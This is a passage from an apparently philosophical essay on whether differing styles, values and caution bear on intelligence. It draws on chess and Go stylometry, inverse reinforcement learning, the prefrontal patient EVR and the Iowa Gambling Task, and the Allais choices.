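That figure excludes openings, because the researchers used each game only from move 15 onwards. Many players memorise a few openings and repeat them for years, so early moves can identify people without showing much about how they decide. With whole games the success rate rose to 98%, but a simple program that tallied five early moves per game reached 93%. When the same program used five moves from move 15 onwards instead, its success rate was only about 24%.

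A player's strength could also identify them, since beginners make mistakes that strong players don't. The researchers therefore repeated the test on players with ratings close to 1900, and the success rate was 92.6%. The increase from 86% was probably due to the smaller number of candidates. This is good evidence for the descriptive claim that equally able agents can differ in style. It isn't conclusive, because equal ratings only mean that two players get equal results. One may attack well and play endgames badly while the other does the reverse, and the network could be recognising their different mistakes.

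### How much of a move is individual

Predicting a particular person's next move is harder than recognising her from moves she has already made. Earlier models of individuals needed about 5,000 games by that person, or roughly 1,000 hours of play. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced that to 20 games. They started with a model that predicts human moves from the position and the player's rating, then trained it further on players of many skill levels who had long records. For a new player, the system finds the person in that set she most resembles and adjusts from there.

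Given 20 games by a player it had not seen before, the model predicted her moves correctly 53.2% of the time, compared with 51.4% when it used only the position and her rating. Earlier models gained about as much from 5,000 games. So knowing who is playing improves accuracy by only a couple of percentage points.

Such small tendencies can still identify someone given enough moves. It is almost impossible to tell a coin that lands heads 53% of the time from a fair one in ten tosses. In 10,000 tosses, the biased coin should give about 300 extra heads, which is six times the standard deviation for a fair coin. A chess player's style seems to be a similarly slight bias across thousands of decisions, so a single move usually reveals very little about who played it.

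### Comparing choices in the same situation

Stylometry can identify a player without showing that she would choose differently from anyone else in the same position. McIlroy-Young and colleagues split one player's games as White into those she began with the king's pawn and those she began with the queen's pawn. The two groups' averages were typically as far apart as those of different people. Even profiles built only from later moves closely matched players' favourite openings. Since different openings lead to different kinds of position, the network must identify a player partly from the problems she tends to face, rather than from how she solves them.

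Lin avoids this difficulty with a measure he calls *playstyle distance*. First, he sorts game situations into groups, so that situations in the same group count as the same. He then finds the groups that both players have encountered, compares how often each player took each action there, and averages the differences:

$$d(A,B) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} W\big(\pi_A(\cdot \mid s),\ \pi_B(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

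*S* is the set of shared situations, and π_A(· | *s*) is the proportion of times player A took each action in situation *s*. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn A's pattern into B's.

Suppose two Go players share two situations. In one, the first player attacks 80% of the time and the second 50%, so *W* is 0.3 if we count any change of action as a distance of 1. In the other, they attack 60% and 50% of the time, so *W* is 0.1. Their playstyle distance is the average, 0.2. Lin found that it works better to give common situations more weight. If the first situation comes up three times as often as the second, the distance becomes ¾ × 0.3 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.25. (His usual version of *W* squares the distances before adding them up, though in one racing game the simpler version did slightly better.)

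Deciding which situations count as the same is the hard part. Two screens from a video game almost never match exactly, and when Lin compared raw screens from a racing simulator, his measure did no better than guessing. He then trained a neural network to sort screens into about a million groups. It had to reconstruct each screen from its group and also predict the player's next action, so that the groups would preserve differences that matter to a decision. When he dropped the prediction task, two records of play went from sharing about 187 groups to sharing between one and two, and the measure got much worse at telling drivers apart.

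Lin tested the measure by asking it to match two records of play by the same player:

| Game | Players | Candidates | Correct matches | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS, a racing simulator | Programmed drivers | 25 | 70% | 4% |
| Seven Atari video games | Learning programs | 20 | 80% to 99%, depending on the game | 5% |
| 2048, a number puzzle | One learning program at ten stages | 10 | 99% | 10% |
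| Go, first ten moves only | People | 200 | 97% | 0.5% |

The Go result used 100 games by each player to build a profile and another 100 to test it. On complete games, the plain distance scored 96.5%, and a variant that also counts how many situations two players have in common scored 97.5%. With five games per player, no version of Lin's method scored above 24%. An improved version of the chess stylometry method scored 98.5% on complete games, a little better than Lin's, but it has to learn from games labelled by player, whereas Lin's network learned Go from moves and results alone.

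Success in identifying players from their first ten moves mostly reflects their choice of openings, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues took care to exclude as evidence. The 200 players also ranged widely in ability, from 1 dan to 9 dan, and Lin reports no test restricted to players of similar rank. The results for chess players rated near 1900 therefore better support the descriptive claim.

The 2048 result shows the same problem in a different way. Its ten "players" were one program after one million games of practice, two million, and so on up to ten million, so they differed in how much they had learned. Playstyle distance distinguished them almost perfectly because it detects differences in behaviour, including differences in skill.

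### Does style fade as players improve?

If strong players converge on the best moves, as Lin's picture of an all-knowing player suggests, they should be harder to tell apart than weak ones. At first sight, a test by McIlroy-Young and colleagues supports this. When they ran their network on 408 top-ranked players from two websites, it picked the right player from 2,157 candidates only 31% of the time.

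But the network was trained on amateurs' games and may have missed whatever distinguishes experts. The experts' games also included formats other than blitz. The network's training can't explain why the success rate of the simple program that tallies five moves, which needs no training, also fell, from about 24% to 4%. Something about the games themselves made these players harder to identify. Experts might converge on good moves, but it could equally be that they know more openings, or that people play differently when they have less time.

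Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, looked at the very top of the game. They took sixteen leading players of the twentieth century, half of them world champions, from José Raúl Capablanca to Viswanathan Anand. They placed every move on a flat map, divided the map into a grid of 15 by 15 squares, and counted how often each player's moves fell in each square. To compare two such distributions, *P* and *Q*, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

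$$JSD(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

*D*(*P* ∥ *M*) is the information lost by using *M* in place of *P*. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. Two batches of games by the same champion differed by at most 0.069, while batches by different champions differed by at least 0.101.

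Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that part of this may be due to changes in chess theory, and the method did tend to place players from the same period closer together. Period can't explain everything, because several of the sixteen, such as Anatoly Karpov and Viktor Korchnoi, were contemporaries who faced each other for years. Favourite openings could explain more, since the method doesn't remove them.

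The researchers also built imitators of the sixteen players and tested them in two ways, with conflicting results. An imitator that picked the most likely move matched the real player 45.5% of the time. Adding a search through possible continuations lowered that rate to 26.3% but brought the overall distribution of moves closer to the player's own. The researchers concede that the search may only have smoothed the distribution. Still, someone can plausibly play like Mikhail Tal without choosing the moves he would have chosen.

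The sixteen players show that individual style persists at the highest level, but without a comparison group of weaker players they can't show whether players become less distinctive as they improve. Tang and colleagues say that strength strongly influences style, since a novice is unlikely to have a master's strategic ideas. Style therefore probably changes as players improve, but it could become more varied, become less varied or stay about as varied as before. A fair test would train a separate network for each rating band, with equal numbers of players and games and the same time limits, and compare the success rates.

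### Ties, errors and limited thinking time

A rational-choice theorist can accept all these findings, because she has ordinary explanations for why players differ. A simple endgame illustrates these explanations. White has a king on g6 and a queen on a1, Black has only a king on g8, and it is White's turn.

- Moving the queen to a8 is checkmate.
- Moving it to g7 is also checkmate.
- Moving it to a3 wins one move later. Black's king has to go to h8, and the queen then gives mate on f8.
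- Moving it to f6 throws the win away. Black is not in check but has no legal move, which is stalemate, and the game is a draw.

One player might always give mate on a8 and another always on g7. An observer could learn to tell them apart, but neither is the better player. A player who moves to f6 has made an error, unless she wanted a draw. If she makes this error regularly, it will also help identify her.

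The move to a3 is less clear. It doesn't change the result, since a win in two counts the same as a win in one. The player may have overlooked both mates, or she may have seen a winning move and stopped looking. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people with limited time and information often *satisfice*, meaning they take the first option that is good enough. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed a related approach called *resource-rational analysis*, which looks for the way of thinking that would give an agent the best results once the time and effort of thinking are counted against them.

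This can create styles even among players who all want to win and manage their time perfectly. Suppose two players are short of time and have each found a move that gives them a 90% chance of winning. Twenty more seconds of thought would turn up a move that gives them 95%, but they may need those seconds later. For a slow thinker, losing those seconds lowers the 95% to 87%, so she should play at once. For a quick thinker, it lowers the 95% only to 93%, so she should keep thinking. Over many games, the slow thinker will look decisive and the quick one careful. Such differences probably helped McIlroy-Young and colleagues, since all their amateurs were playing blitz.

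In this example, style is some evidence of intelligence, since the careful player plays that way because she thinks faster. But her speed also explains her better results. The slow thinker would win less often if she imitated the careful style.

Lin can reply that nobody can calculate exactly how much to calculate. Working out the best use of the next twenty seconds takes time, and so does deciding whether to work it out. At some point the player has to rely on a habit she hasn't justified, and Lin calls this kind of stopping point a belief. The rational-choice theorist can agree that such habits are unavoidable, but will add that they bear on how intelligent a player is because some of them win more games than others.

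### From moves to motives

So far the players' goal has been obvious, because people who play chess usually want to win. Elsewhere an observer has to infer people's goals from their behaviour, and people who behave differently may still have the same goal. Lin notes that learning programs with the same algorithm and reward can behave differently because their networks start from different random numbers. His twenty Atari programs were five copies of each of four algorithms, and his measure could distinguish even copies of the same algorithm, which differed in little besides this random start.

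The attempt to work backwards from behaviour to goals is known in AI as *inverse reinforcement learning*. Its usual target is a reward function, which gives a score to every action in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't reveal it. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which stands for everything that leads from what she wants to what she does, including her biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy π, the rule that says what she does in each situation:

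$$p(R) = \pi$$

They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up, so more observation can't help him. He still can't work out *p* and *R* separately, much as someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell what they are.

Take the player who always gives mate on a8. Here are three explanations of her choice in that position:

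| Explanation | Reward for a8 | Reward for any other move | How she picks a move | How well she does by her own standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Perfectly |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | As badly as possible |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Plays a8 whatever the rewards are | No move is better or worse |

We can extend each explanation to every other position by treating whatever move she would make there in the same way. All three then predict the same moves for the rest of her life. The habit explanation fits any reward function because it doesn't depend on rewards, so she might even want to lose.

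More natural explanations have the same problem. Suppose she wants to win and plays reasonably well, with planner *p* and reward *R*. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward function as *p* would treat its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

So her moves fit equally well with the theory that she wants to lose and is reasonably bad at losing. An assistant that tried to help her using only her moves could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever such an assistant does, it falls short on some reward function by at least half the worst possible amount.

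The last column of the table is awkward for the rational-choice account, because the same moves make the player a perfect chooser under one explanation and the worst possible chooser under another. In chess we avoid the problem by agreeing to judge everyone by whether they win, but the player may have a different standard.

A defender of the account can answer that a fact may exist even if behaviour doesn't reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann's planner records only which rewards lead to which behaviour, not how the agent gets from one to the other. Examining a chess program's code would show whether it looks up a stored move or compares the results of several. The player's brain presumably also differs depending on whether she is acting from habit or weighing her options.

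### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, although most people would dismiss the three in the table as contrived and look for something simpler. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question.

The argument starts from the simplest explanation that fits the player, whatever it is. That explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. A program that contains the explanation therefore needs only a few more lines to produce the policy, and a few more to turn the policy into any of the three contrived explanations. For the maximiser, these last lines give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else,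 and add an instruction to take the highest reward. If the simplest explanation has complexity *K*, each contrived one has a complexity of at most *K* + *c*, where *c* is the length of the extra lines. All three are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest explanation that fits her.

A sensible explanation probably needs to be longer, because it has to include where the person goes wrong and by how much. For example, psychologists have found that making people think of the last digits of their social security number changes what they will pay for goods. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to include the size of the effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone asks the questions in a different order. Armstrong and Mindermann present these points as an informal argument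 and call the conclusion a conjecture.

One could object that the contrived explanations depend on the sensible one. The shortest way to describe a good player's "habit" may be to write a program that tries to win and call its output a habit. The contrived explanation would then contain the sensible one, and a clever observer might extract it. But even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its mirror image, in which the player wants to lose and chooses moves that defeat her aim, would be only a couple of minus signs longer. Simplicity therefore gives almost no reason to believe that she wants to win rather than lose.

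The result also depends on the programming language. The sensible explanation would be extremely short in a language that used the single character 0 to stand for it. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. In the chess example, we might assume that people care about results, so a reward can depend on winning but not on moving the queen to a8 for its own sake. Some decision theorists similarly limit how options can be redescribed.

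Inverse reinforcement learning has always relied on some assumption of this kind. A common one is *noisy rationality*, which says that people choose better options more often and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In symbols, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to

$$e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the value of the action and β says how reliable the person is. If a win is worth 1, a draw is worth ½ and β is 10, each winning move in the endgame is *e*⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the stalemate. This rules out the player who is trying to lose, but it goes wrong when mistakes are systematic. A beginner who has never heard of stalemate might move her queen to f6 every time, and the method would conclude that she likes draws.

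Some researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferred them along with the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more recent project as a promising first try. It starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. They are more doubtful about resource-rational analysis, which could in theory explain many biases as the best use of limited computation in the environment where humans evolved, and so help an observer predict the planner. This looks extremely difficult to do, and it wrongly assumes that people's goals roughly match evolutionary fitness. All these approaches are consistent with the theorem, because each supplies an assumption of the kind the theorem shows is necessary.

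The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett had reached a similar conclusion long before, by studying language and mind. Davidson imagined an interpreter among people whose language she doesn't know. What they say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, and she knows neither. She can make progress only by assuming that their beliefs are mostly consistent and, in her own view, mostly true. This assumption is called the *principle of charity*. If no charitable interpretation worked, Davidson thought, she would have no reason to say that they had beliefs.

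Dennett used the example of a chess computer. To predict its next move, we could trace the electricity through its circuits or study its program, but it is far easier to suppose it wants to win, consider what it knows about the position, and work out what it ought to do. He called this taking the *intentional stance*. He held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact about whether it has them.

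If Davidson and Dennett are right, we can't describe a player's style, such as a love of risk or a distrust of endgames, without first assuming that she mostly acts sensibly on what she wants and believes. This principle of charity rules out the perfect minimiser, because we couldn't recognise an agent that always did the worst thing by its own standard as wanting anything. Both points fit the rational-choice account.

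But assuming that a player is rational doesn't rule out the explanation that she is a perfect maximiser who never makes a mistake. To reject it, an interpreter has to assume something about what people want, such as that they don't value moving a queen to a8 for its own sake. Anyone who judges a player's choices by the player's own standard has therefore already judged which standards she could plausibly have. This supports the modest claim. It also helps Lin, because it makes beliefs and values harder to separate from the quality of reasoning than the word "inputs" suggests.

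The strong claim needs more than this, because charity sets only a minimum, which very different beliefs and values can meet. An interpreter can understand both a player who likes to finish games quickly and one who likes to draw them out, but that gives her no reason to call either more intelligent than the other.

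## Patients who reason normally but decide badly

An interpreter who assumes that people mostly act sensibly on what they want would struggle to make sense of a patient known as EVR. He was a successful accountant who, at 35, had surgery to remove a large tumour pressing on the front of his brain. Afterwards he did well on tests of reasoning but made one ruinous decision after another. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described him in 1985, and Damasio called him Elliot in his book *Descartes' Error* (1994). EVR seems to have kept his ability to reason but lost much of his ability to value. If so, his case may help show whether an intelligent agent needs both.

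### EVR before and after the operation

*Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes EVR as a happily married father of two and a leader in his community before his operation. The operation left him with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, just above the eyes. Loring and Meador (2006) recount in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* that he went back to work after three months, but then quit to join a building partnership with a former colleague whom the company had fired. He lost all his savings in the partnership. Later employers fired him, usually because he was late and disorganised. His wife left him, he moved in with his parents, and a second marriage also ended in divorce.

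Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, quote more details from the 1985 report. Family and friends had warned EVR about his business partner. He also had trouble with small decisions. To choose a restaurant, he would compare seating plans, menus, atmosphere and management, then drive to each place to see how busy it was. After hours of this, he still couldn't decide.

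His test results did not reveal any of this. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he scored normally or better on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and executive function (planning and self-control). He got perfect scores on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. When researchers described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, his solutions were about as good as healthy people's, so he could presumably have advised someone else to avoid a dubious business partner.

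However, these patients do not reason entirely normally. Schneider and Koenigs describe less structured, more lifelike tasks on which patients with this damage do worse. In a simulated search for an apartment, they took longer than healthy people and found fewer suitable apartments. They also thought of fewer workable ways to deal with everyday problems, such as being unable to pay a restaurant bill. Most definitions of reasoning include thinking of options.

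Extensive frontal damage doesn't always ruin a person's judgement. Around 1940, surgeons in Montreal removed about a third of the mass of both frontal lobes from a man known as KM, who had severe epilepsy after a skull fracture. His IQ score rose from 83 to 94, he became much better company, and he later joined the army and managed his own money. Loring and Meador point out that the tissue was already damaged and was causing his seizures, so removing it may have done little further harm. They also suspect that practice and a change of test form explain some of the rise in his scores.

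### Four decks of cards

For years, researchers had no laboratory test that EVR failed. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced one, which other researchers named the Iowa Gambling Task. A player gets a $2,000 loan in play money and turns over cards one at a time from any of four decks, trying to make as much money as possible. Every card pays her something, but some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, though she doesn't know this in advance.

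| Deck | Gain on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Loses $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | Gains $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Gains $250 |

At these rates, a player who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than her loan, while one who kept to C and D would gain $2,500. But she can learn this only by playing, and she can't calculate it exactly along the way. When Bechara and colleagues asked some healthy people with superior memory and IQ to track the penalties aloud, even they couldn't give net figures for the decks.

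The researchers tested 44 healthy adults, EVR and six patients like him, and nine patients with damage in other parts of the brain. Nearly everyone began by trying all four decks and going back to A and B, which pay more. The healthy players gradually moved to C and D and returned to the bad decks only occasionally. EVR also took several cards from C and D, but then went back to A and B more and more often. The six similar patients did much the same, whereas the nine with damage elsewhere played like healthy people. Healthy players who repeated the test improved, but EVR took it three more times over the following months and never did better.

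Bechara and colleagues had picked these patients partly because the patients made bad decisions in daily life. The experiment therefore showed that the task could detect a problem the patients were known to have. It couldn't show how often damage to this region causes it.

Bechara and colleagues considered three explanations: the patients might crave rewards too much, not mind punishment, or be insensitive to future consequences of any kind. To decide between these, the researchers reversed the schedule, so that the penalty came at once and the reward later. The patients now gave more weight to the immediate penalty than to the later reward, which counts against the first two explanations. In the original game, a heavy loss also put them off a deck for a few turns, as it did healthy players. The researchers concluded that the patients had a kind of "myopia" for the future.

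### Feelings as markers

Damasio explains this myopia with the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means bodily). He proposed that when someone considers an option, her body reacts partly as it did to similar outcomes in the past. The thought of lending money to an unreliable cousin may make her stomach tighten before she has worked out what could go wrong. Her brain can also reproduce the feeling without the rest of the body. Either way, the feeling marks the option as bad, so she can drop it and spend her time on the others. He offered this as an alternative to theories that explain decisions by conditioning alone or by thought alone.

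On this account, EVR could picture each restaurant as clearly as anyone, but picturing them gave him no feeling for or against any of them. He therefore had to compare them feature by feature, and no feature was enough to decide between them.

The main evidence came from measurements of sweat. Damp skin conducts electricity better, so researchers can measure small emotional reactions with electrodes on the hand. In a 1997 study, Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues found that healthy players began to sweat more before they took a card from a bad deck, while the patients did not. They also reported that healthy players started to avoid the bad decks before they could say why, and inferred that bodily signals can guide a choice before conscious knowledge does.

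### What healthy players know

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than this. The 1997 study had relied on broad questions, such as asking players to tell all they knew about the game, and people often leave hunches out of their answers to such questions. Maia and McClelland gave the task to 40 students. Half answered the original questions. The other half had to rate every deck, estimate its gains and losses, and name the deck they would keep if they could have only one. They did this after the first 20 cards and then after every ten.

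Students who chose well could nearly always name a good deck, and in most cases their estimates justified preferring it. Some students knew which decks were better but didn't choose from them. Good play can therefore be explained without unconscious markers. Maia and McClelland did not claim to have ruled such markers out, since people who can report something may not have used it when they chose.

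Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. They were right, and this leaves room for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which feelings help people act on what they already know. That version fits the patients quite well. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) had already noted that patients may realise what their actions will lead to and still not act accordingly.

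But the evidence from sweat is also ambiguous. The bad decks have larger swings between gains and losses, so players may sweat because they are uncertain, not because they sense a bad choice. Maia and McClelland cite a modified game in which the good decks had the larger swings. Players in that game sweated more before choosing from the good decks but kept choosing them.

Maia and McClelland also doubted that the patients were short-sighted. In this game the penalty comes on the same card as the gain, so a player who cared only about the next card would still do best with C and D. They thought the patients' trouble was that A and B look excellent at first. Deck B pays $100 nine times in a row before its first penalty of $1,250. Patients and healthy players both come to like the deck, but only the healthy players are able to give it up.

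Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this idea by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer began with a run of gains. Patients with the same kind of damage then played about as well as healthy people. Fellows and Farah also found that such patients could learn which of two options was rewarded but had difficulty when the two switched. In an earlier study, some patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could report that the options had switched but kept making the old choice. The difficulty seems to arise when a rewarding choice stops being rewarding. EVR's perfect score at card sorting suggests that it doesn't extend to changing rules in general.

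### How reliable is the finding?

Later research supports parts of this picture. Messimeris and colleagues found that trouble adapting when rewards are switched is among the most consistent effects of damage to this region. Some teams found that patients differ from healthy people in impatience and risk-taking, but others found no difference. The largest study that Schneider and Koenigs discuss mapped the injuries of 344 patients. It found that poor performance on the gambling task was most strongly associated with damage to the ventromedial region, while poor performance on ordinary tests of executive function was associated with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

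The evidence from the task itself is weaker. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) combined 39 samples totaling 994 people with brain injuries of all kinds. On average they scored 0.57 standard deviations below healthy people, a moderate difference. But small studies reported larger differences than big ones, which often happens when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.20, and the true difference could be zero. Too few studies reported where the injury was for Moore and colleagues to analyze patients like EVR separately. Results vary between individual studies. One team found that only patients with ventromedial damage did badly, while another found that 15 patients with prefrontal damage did no worse than 30 healthy people.

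At least one team has even reported an advantage. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (2021) compared healthy people with 16 patients who had damage on one side of the middle prefrontal cortex and one rare patient, MJ, who had damage on both sides. The damage was associated with less biased choices, even though MJ had come to the clinic with a disturbed personality. Evidently, a single task can miss what goes wrong in a patient's life, or even score it as a strength.

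The evidence that such damage can wreck people's decisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence for Damasio's explanation of why. Researchers have described the same pattern in many patients besides EVR, but it is still uncertain whether bodily feelings are what the patients lack.

### Is something wrong with the inputs?

Defenders of the modest claim that an agent needs some beliefs and values to be intelligent at all can cite EVR. He could remember, calculate and foresee consequences, but he couldn't run his life. If he had lost the ability to value things, his case suggests that intact reasoning is not enough for competent action.

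A rational-choice theorist can reply that EVR's reasoning was fine but lacked the right inputs, because his utility function was missing or unstable. In the same way, a good calculator gives useless answers if nobody enters the right numbers.

The evidence doesn't fit the idea that EVR lacked a utility function. Without one, he would have had no preferences, so none of his choices could have been bad by his own standard, and he wouldn't have minded losing his savings. But patients like him generally enjoy winning money as much as other people do, according to Messimeris and colleagues. EVR also spent hours choosing restaurants, which suggests he cared where he ate.

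An unstable utility function is more plausible. Messimeris and colleagues report that patients' choices vary more from one occasion to the next but are rarely cyclical, so patients are not usually open to the money pump. Instability can still leave them worse off. Suppose a patient gets 10 units of enjoyment from an Italian restaurant and 8 from a fish restaurant, but on three evenings in ten the fish restaurant seems better to him when he chooses. If he always goes where he expects to enjoy himself more, his average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, compared with 10 if he always chose the Italian. This loss is small, but the same instability in decisions about a house or a marriage could do him serious harm.

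The patient never makes a mistake if we judge him by how things seem to him each evening. The theorist can say he chooses badly only by judging him by his lasting preference. That seems right, but applying a lasting preference at the moment of choice is something an agent does, and can do well or badly, so it is hard to call a failure to do it a faulty input.

The difficulty is greater if the patients mainly have trouble with switched rewards. Schneider and Koenigs describe an experiment in which people ate as much as they wanted of one food and then chose between foods. Healthy people chose something else, but patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the food they were full of. They presumably wanted it less, and nothing suggests they had forgotten eating it. Similarly, some patients in the gambling task could say which decks were bad but kept choosing them. If they also wanted to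 win, then their beliefs and values were both in order, and the step from these to a choice failed.

In that case the rational-choice theorist should conclude, by her own definition, that the patients have become less intelligent. An ordinary IQ test would not show this decline. She can accept that, since she never said that IQ tests measure intelligence as she defines it. But she can't then say that EVR's intelligence was untouched and only his inputs were at fault.

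The "missing input" reply implies the modest claim. If an agent can't act competently until someone supplies a utility function, then having one is a condition of acting competently. This doesn't hurt the theorist's position, because she had to accept the modest claim from the start. EVR's case makes the claim more than a point about definitions, because it is good evidence against the idea, which Hume also rejected, that a person who reasons well enough will automatically come to prefer the better option.

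EVR's case doesn't support the strong claim, because it compares the same man before and after he lost the ability to use his values, rather than people who value different things. The case of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose frontal lobes were pierced by an iron rod in 1848, shows how easy it is to confuse losing that ability with having different values. His doctor reported that Gage would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles from an old river bed, and gave this as a sign that he could no longer judge money. But a sentimental collector might refuse the same offer. Better evidence that something was wrong with Gage, which Loring and Meador also quote, is that he kept making plans and dropping them as soon as he had arranged them.

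### Should psychologists widen the word?

The psychologist Keith Stanovich thinks it would be a mistake for psychologists to define intelligence so that it includes valuing things sensibly. Many people already use the word that way, and would say that a man who hands his savings to a crook isn't very intelligent, whatever his test scores.

In *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009), Stanovich separates mental capacity from *thinking dispositions*, which include how willing a person is to change her mind, how much evidence she collects, and how far she considers the consequences before she acts. One of his examples is the argument that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. Most students call it valid because the conclusion is true. Yet they can see the error when an argument of the same form concludes that mice are insects because all insects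 need oxygen and mice need oxygen. So they have the capacity to spot the error in the rose argument but aren't disposed to look for it.

Intelligence tests mostly measure capacity, since the tester tells people what the task is and asks them to try their hardest. In daily life nobody does this, and people have to notice for themselves that a decision needs thought. Stanovich assigns thinking dispositions to *rationality*, by which he means having well-founded beliefs and acting to achieve one's goals. He resists calling them intelligence because he thinks the word already has too much prestige. If the word covered everything good about thinking, people would assume that anyone with a high score had all of it. They would also be puzzled whenever a clever person did something foolish, although the capacity that tests measure is only loosely related to rationality.

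Robert Sternberg, another psychologist, makes a different distinction in *Thinking Styles* (1997), between ability and style. He defines a style as a preferred way of using one's abilities. Some people like to invent their own procedures, others like to follow established ones, and others like to judge other people's work. Three equally able students might therefore do best in a research project, a structured course and a seminar on criticism, respectively. A teacher who offers only structured courses will think the second student is the cleverest. This repeats the descriptive claim and adds a warning that observers easily mistake a style that suits the setting for greater ability.

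Elsewhere, Sternberg gives values a larger role. His theory of *successful intelligence* concerns how well people achieve what they want from life, by their own standards and within their own society. People's goals depend on their values, and their intelligence is their skill at reaching those goals, which is close to the rational-choice account. In his theory of *wisdom*, a wise person uses her intelligence and knowledge for a common good and balances her own interests against other people's. An able swindler could therefore count as successfully intelligent but not as wise. Here Sternberg ranks some values above others, as Aristotle did in his account of practical wisdom, but he ranks them as wiser rather than more intelligent.

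With separate words for intelligence and rationality, we can say that EVR kept his intelligence, in the sense that tests measure, and lost some of his rationality. If "intelligence" covered both, we would have to say that he lost part of it and then explain which part. The brain injuries of the 344 patients give some support for separating the two, since deficits on the gambling task and on the tests of executive function were associated with damage in different places. But abilities that depend on different parts of the brain don't always need separate words, since language and spatial reasoning do too, and psychologists count both as intelligence.

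How broadly to define intelligence is partly a matter of convenience. A psychologist could reasonably decide that turning one's values into steady choices is an ability that varies between people, and count it as part of intelligence. She would then score EVR lower after his operation because he could no longer settle on a restaurant, but a preference for fish over pasta would be no reason to change his score.

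## The Allais choices and whether caution is a style or an error

A preference for fish over pasta is plainly one of a person's values, but caution is harder to classify. Two people can agree on the odds of a gamble and on what each prize is worth to them, and one may still turn it down because it is risky while the other accepts. Expected utility theory implies that one of them has made a mistake, unless accepting and declining have exactly equal expected utility. The French economist Maurice Allais disagreed, and in 1953 he published a pair of choices to show why.

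The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of $5 million in the second.

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak imagines how such a person might reason about each choice, and neither line of reasoning is obviously foolish. In the first choice, one option guarantees him a million, and a chance of five million doesn't make up for the possibility of ending up with nothing. In the second, he will probably get nothing whichever option he picks, and the chances of winning are almost the same, so he goes for the bigger prize.

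### How common the pattern is

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran a version with smaller sums in 1979. People chose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. According to *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, 82% took the certain $2,400. When Kahneman and Tversky removed a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, most people chose the chance of $2,500.

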